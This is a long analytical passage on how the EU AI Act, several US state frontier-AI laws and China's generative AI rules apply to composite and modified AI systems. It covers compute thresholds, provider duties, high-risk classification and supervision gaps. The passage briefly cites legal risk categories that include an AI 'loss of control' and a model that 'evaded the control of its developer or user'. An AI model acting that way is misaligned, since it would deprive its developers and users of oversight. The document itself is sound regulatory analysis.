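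If the original is not a systemic-risk model, a modifier who passes the limit only has to cover the modification in the technical documentation, and the new data in the copyright policy and training summary. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original maker can't reasonably foresee the effect of so large a change.

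The test also affects the shared-base case. If four companies each develop a specialist from someone else's base model of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a ninth of the original compute, none becomes a provider. If the base model used 10^24 FLOP and each company adds 3 × 10^24, three times the original, all four become providers, but of separate models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. If one company did all the same training, it might have a single model of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. When a company fine-tunes a model through the maker's interface, it is also unclear who made the modification, and the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

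### When the maker has excluded the EU

An integrator can also become a model's provider without training anything. If it obtains a model outside the EU and builds it into a system that it sells in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market. The model's maker is normally the provider, but the integrator becomes the provider instead if the maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' systems.

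For System A, the integrator could become the provider of up to four general-purpose models in this way. It would have to document models it did not train and summarise training data it may never have seen, because the Commission's narrower duties apply only to modifications. It still would not have a systemic-risk model, because the compute of unrelated models is not added together when they share a provider. For System C, a scaffold around a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the integrator would take on all the systemic-risk duties under the same rule.

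### How firm are these rules?

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that counts differently will probably have to defend its reading.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI do not seem to have been revised by December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for such guidelines but describes the same 10^23 criterion, and the Commission's own page is dated 18 July 2025.

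A change to the 10^25 threshold is more likely. The Commission can make it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. By February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the systemic-risk criteria had dropped down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). No amending act seems to have followed by December, and there is no sign that the Commission has publicly designated a model below the threshold. Any new figure above 1.6 × 10^25 would free System B from the presumption too.

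The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same pre-training run are legally the same model, so some new releases may also benefit from that delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation took effect on 10 August that covers how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that can lead to fines. Later that month the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported, and the requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

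## What does the EU AI Act require of the assembled system?

System A has no systemic-risk duties because it almost certainly counts as four separate models, none above the threshold. It is still an AI system, and the Act has other rules for systems. Most of these depend on what a system is for, so a simple hiring tool can have much heavier duties than a very capable general assistant.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not depend on training compute or the number of models inside. A router over four chat models easily meets it, as does a general model that directs scientific tools. The company that puts the assembled product on the market under its own name is the system's provider, and a company that uses the product in its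 work is a deployer. In systems A, C and D, the integrator would normally be the provider.

### Which duties apply, and when?

| Duties | What brings a system under them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A banned use or effect | Since 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Interacting with people or generating content, among others | Since 2 August 2026; older content generators have until 2 December 2026 to add markings |
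| High-risk, listed uses (Annex III) | An intended use such as hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products (Annex I) | A role in a product such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, sets the dates when the high-risk rules apply. It replaced the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

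A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Integrators of composite systems often replace one model with a newer one. This could well be a significant change, but the amending law doesn't discuss it.

The Act prohibits social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, among other practices, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and that developers may need to build in safeguards.

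The two new bans cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider can break them without intending to produce either if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An integrator that connects an image generator to a language model therefore has to consider what the two can produce together, even if little compute went into training them.

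The transparency duties are lighter. A chatbot's provider must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. In System A, both duties fall on the integrator, whichever model wrote the answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. But these duties do little about dangerous uses. The law firm Jones Walker points out in *Label Me This* (2026) that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label anything.

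### Can a general assistant stay off the high-risk list?

The Act's most demanding rules for systems apply to high-risk ones. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of this work concerns the software around the models. For example, an agent that only summarises email should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them, and the integrator should enforce that limit outside the language model.

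Whether these duties apply depends on the system's use, not its architecture (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. The car insurance app described at the start would probably not be high-risk either, since the list covers pricing for life and health insurance but not car damage claims. If the insurer used the same models to price health insurance, the app would be on the list. Splitting that work among several agents shouldn't change the result, because the whole system's intended use would be the same. Even for a listed use, a provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

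A general assistant is harder to classify because its customers can use it for almost anything. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk duties just by declaring a harmless purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it "may set a high bar".

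The guidelines will not be binding even when final. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared.

If the draft is adopted in its current form, the integrator of System A can either meet the high-risk duties or exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in its contracts, manuals and advertising. Excluding those uses would take the system out of the high-risk category but leave its capabilities unchanged, including any ability to find and exploit software flaws.

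### How does Article 25 divide the duties?

Suppose a recruitment agency buys System A as a general assistant that isn't high-risk, and sets it up to rank applicants. Under Article 25, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's intended purpose. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one and the system remains high-risk after the change.

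System A's integrator is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the agency comply. Under Regulation 2026/1744, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The integrator has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A clear exclusion therefore keeps the integrator's own product off the list and frees it from assisting customers who ignore the exclusion.

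Anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system, including the makers of the four models, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Act exempts tools and components released publicly under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. If one of System A's models is open-weight, its maker would apparently need a written agreement with an integrator that only downloaded the weights, even though the maker may not know the integrator exists. The amending law also made breaches of these duties subject to fines. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may explain how such agreements should work.

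These duties also depend on the system being high-risk. If System A isn't, its integrator can expect only the general documentation that model makers owe to companies building on their models, and open-source makers may not owe even that. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that information gaps are a problem throughout the supply chain, because model makers have more technical expertise while integrators and deployers know more about how the system is used. Model makers also can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects their model to particular tools. An integrator with four suppliers could receive good documentation from each and still have to find out for itself how the models behave together.

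### Why does the Code of Practice reach System C but not System A?

The EU addresses tools and autonomy most closely in its rules for models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how model providers can meet their duties under the Act, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, though Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

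A maker that follows the Code works through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model in ways that bring out its full capabilities, including as part of an agent with tools and a scaffold.
3. It estimates the possible harm, using independent evaluators as well as its own tests, and considers matters such as collusion with other AI systems.
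4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty and for improvements in capability.
5. If the risk is too high, it restricts the model or holds it back, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The maker of the model in System C therefore has to consider what the model could do inside a scaffold like the integrator's, and should leave a margin for better scaffolds. The maker probably won't have tested the integrator's scaffold, and the integrator has no duties under the Code. But the maker has assessed the system's most capable component for severe risks and can keep monitoring it after release.

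These duties don't apply to System A's makers or to the maker of System D's general model, because none of them has a systemic-risk model. The law also defines systemic risk in terms of the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a danger that arises only when four less capable models work together may not count as a systemic risk.

The Code covers the many composite systems that include a frontier model. If an integrator replaces that model with several models below the threshold, the assessment no longer applies, even if the new combination performs just as well.

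### Who supervises System A?

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for systems. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. It also solely supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

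The same-group rule has exceptions. National authorities keep control of systems related to regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Arrangement | Who supervises the models? | Who supervises the assembled system? |
|---|---|---|
| A, integrator independent of the four developers | AI Office | National authority |
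| A, one corporate group made the models and the router | AI Office | AI Office, unless an exception applies |
| A, integrator made one of the four models | AI Office | Unclear |
| A, built into a designated online platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| C, scaffold from an independent company | AI Office | National authority |

In its basic form, System A has models from four unrelated developers and an independent integrator, so a national authority supervises it. The third row is unclear because the amended article refers to "the model" and the system having the same developer, as if each system had only one model. An integrator that combines its own model with three from outside developers could argue for either supervisor.

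The split matters because no single authority is responsible for all of System A. The AI Office can ask the four developers about their models, but an independent integrator answers to the national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement could delay action on agents. If one group makes both the models and the system, the AI Office supervises both. It can order access to the system, inspect premises in the EU and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income.

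Even there, staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, days before the office's powers over models took effect. The amending law requires adequate resources for the office but does not specify a figure.

### Do the existing definitions cover agents?

The European Commission thinks they do, although it calls this view preliminary. It has also invited tenders for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

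Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. They think legislators deliberately created no special category for agents, so that the definition would survive changes in technology. But they found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behaviour while a system runs. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies used to describe what certification bodies are competent to assess, and don't define it.

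They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. That could be a particular problem for composite systems built on rented models. If one of four suppliers updates its model, the assembled system may behave differently even though the integrator has changed nothing.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is that the Act's concepts fit agents badly. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. Its accuracy requirement works for a credit-scoring model with known right answers, but many tasks given to agents have no known right answers. They also find that the Act itself contains relatively little about deliberate misuse, while the Code requires extensive precautions from makers of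 systemic-risk models.

The two positions are compatible, because a system can fall within the definitions and still have few duties. Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are high-risk and contain a systemic-risk model, and these have the most duties under the Act. A general assistant made from models below the systemic-risk threshold may meet neither condition, so their criticisms probably apply even more strongly to it.

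### Which duties address severe risks from System A?

Suppose System A's integrator sells it as an assistant for office work and programming, consistently excludes every listed high-risk use, and later finds that the four models together can carry out serious cyberattacks. No system-level duty in the Act targets that danger. The integrator must tell users they are dealing with AI and mark generated content. The prohibited practices cover some harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, but they don't require anyone to test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

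If the integrator had not excluded the listed uses and the draft guidelines became final, System A would be high-risk from December 2027. Its integrator would then have to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is probably the strongest system-level duty that could apply, and one could read it to include help with an attack that endangers people. But it's uncertain how far regulators would apply that reading to a system whose high-risk status comes from uses such as hiring. The integrator could also avoid the duty by excluding the listed uses in its sales material and contracts.

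If the Commission designated one of the four models as a systemic-risk model, the integrator would still have no new duties. Other EU laws may apply. Nannini and colleagues discuss several, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products. Neither is a substitute for assessing dangerous capabilities before release.

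Incident reporting has the same gap. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the Commission has separate incident-reporting templates for high-risk systems and systemic-risk models. If System A was neither and someone used it in a major cyberattack, the AI Act would not require the integrator or the four model makers to report the attack.

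## How do California, New York and Illinois treat modified and combined models?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. None of the laws has a rule for adding up the computation used to train separate models in one product. Even with such a rule, System A would reach only 16% of the threshold. The laws are less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. Earlier bills in California and New York dealt with modified and combined models more directly, but California's governor vetoed that state's bill and New York's legislators rewrote theirs.

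### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Its main category, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text, was the "covered model", trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill also had a category for copies of such a model, the "covered model derivative", which included:

- an unmodified copy
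- a copy that someone had modified after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

Heavier fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million created a new covered model, and the company that did it became the developer. The compute threshold was a fixed amount, unlike the EU's threshold of a third of the original model's compute. It equaled 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

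Under the bill, post-training modifications included giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and integrating it into other software. Before training began, the developer needed a testing procedure that covered both the original model and its derivatives. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The maker of the model in System C would therefore have had to consider scaffolds like the integrator's before release. The developer's duty to be able to shut everything down applied only to copies it controlled.

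The list above covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A cheaper fine-tune would usually have been covered anyway once someone connected it to other software, which looks like a drafting slip.

Under SB 1047, every derivative had to begin as a copy of a covered model, so the bill would not have covered System A either. The bill mentioned combinations with "other models" only to limit the developer's responsibility. Harm from a combination would not have counted if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it.

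### The definitions in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Act has no category for derivatives, no separate line for fine-tuning and no cost condition. Its coverage depends on five definitions, given here from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

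1. An **artificial intelligence model** is an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs.
2. A **foundation model** is an AI model that meets three conditions: its training data are broad, its design aims at general rather than specialised output, and people can adapt it to many different kinds of task.
3. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
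4. A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that specification.
5. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The definition of a model is broad because it closely resembles the EU's definition of an AI system. A router and the models behind it could arguably count as one "machine-based system" and therefore as one model. Even then, an integrator that only assembles other companies' models would not be a frontier developer, because it has not trained anything.

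Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

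The revenue condition therefore determines how heavy a developer's duties are, but SB 53 covers only developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company that owned only System A would have no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

### Two modified models

Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An unrelated company, call it Northgate, then trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

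Northgate's version is probably a frontier model under the Act, because the compute count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* both describe the count as cumulative. That description clearly fits a company that keeps training its own model, but it fits Northgate less well, because the Act refers to what "the developer" applies to an earlier model and doesn't define "developer" as a standalone term.

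Whether Northgate is a frontier developer matters more, because the duties belong to developers. Northgate itself has used only a fifth of the required computation, so it is not a frontier developer if "the person has used" means the person's own computation. But the specification it has to meet includes the original training run, so one could also argue that Northgate inherits the other company's 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not resolve this. If Northgate doesn't inherit the computation, nobody has any duties for the frontier model, since the original company's model was below the threshold.

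Suppose a start-up called Southgate uses 10^22 FLOP, a trivial amount, to fine-tune an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The result is still a frontier model, and the original company still has its duties for the model it released.

| Company | Its own computation | Total behind its version | Status if only its own computation counts | Status if it inherits the original run |
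|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Southgate | 10^22 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Probably a frontier developer |

Treating Southgate as a frontier developer would be odd, because anyone who lightly fine-tuned a large open-weight model would then have to report incidents, and to publish a transparency report if the change was substantial. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which supports counting only Southgate's own computation. But if the same rule applies to Northgate, it can take a model over the threshold without acquiring any duties. A court might distinguish the two by holding that Southgate modified a frontier model while Northgate trained one, but the definitions contain no such distinction and set no minimum for a modifier's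 share.

SB 1047 would have handled Southgate's case better, because its fixed threshold left the original developer responsible for small changes. It would also have had trouble with Northgate's case, because its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models already covered.

SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no matching rule for their computation. One subsidiary could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another could continue the training. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might let a regulator treat the two subsidiaries as one developer. SB 53's definitions don't include that phrase.

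### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, printed as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by knowledge distillation from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Training on a larger model's output counted as distillation only if the smaller model had similar or equivalent capabilities.

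The distillation provision could have covered models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour. Training one of System A's models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would then take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, slightly more than the provision's minimum. If its maker had distilled it from a frontier model, the model might have counted as a frontier model too. The EU's count, by contrast, leaves out the computation used to train the parent model.

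However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. A small firm that made one distilled model for $5.6 million would have been exempt. The provision would mainly have stopped a leading laboratory from treating its own smaller models as unregulated.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with definitions almost identical to California's. It drops both the distillation provision and the dollar-cost test, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes.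 A distilled model now counts only if it is a foundation model whose own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

New York also dropped its most direct rule on composite systems. The original Act required a large developer to describe how it tested whether someone could misuse or modify its model, combine it with other software, or run it with "increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This requirement would have covered scaffolds and the larger run-time budgets that AISI tested. The Act would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither rule is in the amended transparency requirements. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

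These rules would have applied only to makers of frontier models, so they would have improved the testing of System C's model but would not have covered a combination of smaller, independently trained models.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has copied most of California's definitions and added a requirement for independent safety audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in group revenue.

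A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

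The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework and the Act's disclosure rules, but does not have to test the model inside other companies' products. If the framework does not cover scaffolds, the developer could presumably pass the audit without testing any.

An earlier draft of California's law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

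| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
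| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois also defines a frontier developer differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The definition omits the words "the person has used", which makes it slightly easier to argue that the original training run counts as Northgate's, but the wording is still too loose to settle the question.

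### Who is responsible when another company adds a scaffold?

Under all three laws, the duties for System C stay with the maker of the model. "Deploying" a frontier model includes making it available to a third party for combination with other software, so the maker's transparency duties apply when it gives the integrator access. The integrator has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties of its own. Nelson Mullins reads SB 53 as keeping a frontier developer responsible for a model once it has qualified, even if its later use of computation falls below the threshold.

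The definition of catastrophic risk also mentions combinations. All three laws cover a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
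- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion would apply if System C's model only translated a menu in the attackers' software, but clearly not if it planned and carried out an attack on a power grid through the integrator's tools. By implication, the maker must consider combinations in which its model contributes materially to harm.

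But the laws don't explicitly require tests of such combinations. Each lists ten topics for a large developer's framework, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and cybersecurity, but not scaffolds, tools or additional run-time computation. A developer that tested its model only in a simple harness might still satisfy the publication rules, although it would find it harder to claim that it had assessed every foreseeable risk. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and calls for testing the model as part of an agent.

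An integrator's new scaffold probably does not require a new transparency report. A model's maker must publish one for a "substantially modified version" of the model, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. The scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the integrator, not the maker, releases the finished product.

Incidents are harder to handle, because the maker must report those involving its models but may know little about what happened inside the integrator's product. Hochul's memorandum on signing the original Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. This suggests that she expected the original developer to report even then.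 The amended Act's section on reporting does not say this, although it lets a developer correct its report later.

An integrator that runs a downloaded copy of System C's model probably cannot be penalised for failing to file a disclosure statement in New York. The state requires a large frontier developer to file one before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, and that wording could be read to include the integrator. But the clause penalises only people who lack a filing that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

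### The four example systems under state law

| System | Training compute as a share of 10^26 | Does it contain a frontier model in the statutory sense? | Who has duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a router over four models | 4% each, 16% together | No | Nobody |
| B, the same models merged | 16% | No | Nobody |
| C, a scaffold around another company's model | Above 100% | Yes | The model's maker |
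| D, a general model with narrow scientific tools | Below 10% for the general model | No | Nobody |

"Nobody" here means that nobody has duties because of System A. One of its developers could also own a much larger model and have duties for that model.

The EU presumes that the merged model in System B is a systemic-risk model, but the model would need more than six times as much training computation to reach the threshold in the three states. The tools in System D are even further from coverage. They used little training compute, and a model that only predicts protein structures is presumably not adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

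If a state added up the training computation of System A's parts, an integrator would need 26 models of that size to exceed the threshold. Summing would matter more for larger components. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would together exceed the threshold, at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither is a frontier model under state law. In the EU, each would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model. An integrator in the United States can therefore build a composite system from much more capable parts than one in the EU before any part triggers these duties.

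The three laws count modifications to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and don't specify whether both original training runs count when a company merges two models. Current examples don't raise this question, but merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would, because the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. The case for counting both runs is strongest if the same company trained both models. If it kept them separate behind a router, a regulator would have to rely on the broad definition of a model, which seems a much weaker argument.

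These laws would not require anyone to report a serious cyberattack by System A, because a "critical safety incident" always involves a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving other foundation models, but System A's developers and integrator may not be frontier developers.

### Could the definitions change?

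California's legislators recognised that the threshold might miss dangerous models. They found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The findings do not cover combinations of such models.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments until June 2026 on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both criteria favour a simple count of training compute. A rule for composite systems would be harder to design around them, because an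 integrator may choose the components long after their makers have trained them. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to adopt them.

Federal law is the other possible source of change. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute. At the Illinois signing in July 2026, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. No federal statute overriding the three laws seems to have followed by December, and none of the three states seems to have amended its law's definitions since.

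California and New York can let developers follow a designated federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits. If federal law adopts its own definition of a frontier model, California's department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A federal definition that covered composite systems could therefore influence California's law, while one limited to single models would make a broader state definition less likely.

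## Do China's rules on AI services close the gap?

China's rules close part of the gap. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public and set no minimum for training compute. System A triggers no duties under the three US state laws, but it would in China as soon as the public there could use it. The rules don't apply to a system that a company uses only internally, and the official safety tests mainly cover illegal or harmful content and do little to test for dangerous skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

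### Who counts as a provider?

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content. A company can be a provider even if it offers the service only through a programming interface, and the definition doesn't require it to have trained a model. System A's integrator would therefore be a provider.

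Providers are legally responsible, as producers, for the content their services generate. They must protect personal information, handle complaints, and report illegal content to the authorities. They must also fix the cause of the illegal content, for example by training the model further. An integrator that rents four models can't retrain them, so it would have to rely on its own filters or on the models' makers.

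The Measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They don't define "the public", which matters a lot for business software. In an August commentary, the law firm Han Kun (2023) argued that consumer products are clearly covered and that products sold to businesses may be too, if those businesses use them to serve the public, for example as customer-service chatbots. It also thought a company could be a provider if it calls another firm's model through an interface or wraps an existing product in its own.

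### Filing and registration

Some duties apply only to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence public debate or get people to act together. The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment before any generative service opened to the public (Library of Congress, 2023), but the final version requires one only for this narrower group, which probably includes general chat assistants.

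The city of Guangzhou's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* explains how the procedures work in practice:

1. For the security assessment, the provider evaluates its own service and writes a report.
2. For algorithm filing, it gives the authorities the service's name, purpose and type of algorithm, along with a self-assessment. The deadline is ten working days after launch.
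3. For generative AI service filing, often called model filing, it sends the security assessment, a list of blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts to the provincial internet regulator. If the service passes the provincial tests, the national regulator reviews it again.
4. Registration replaces the third step for a public service that directly calls a model someone has already filed. The applicant doesn't have to submit a security assessment report.

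Applicants supply test accounts with and without their added content filters so officials can compare the two. The guide describes a national review for both filings and registrations. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) reports that local offices handle registrations. By 28 February 2026, providers had filed 796 services and registered 481 applications or functions, so building on a filed model is common.

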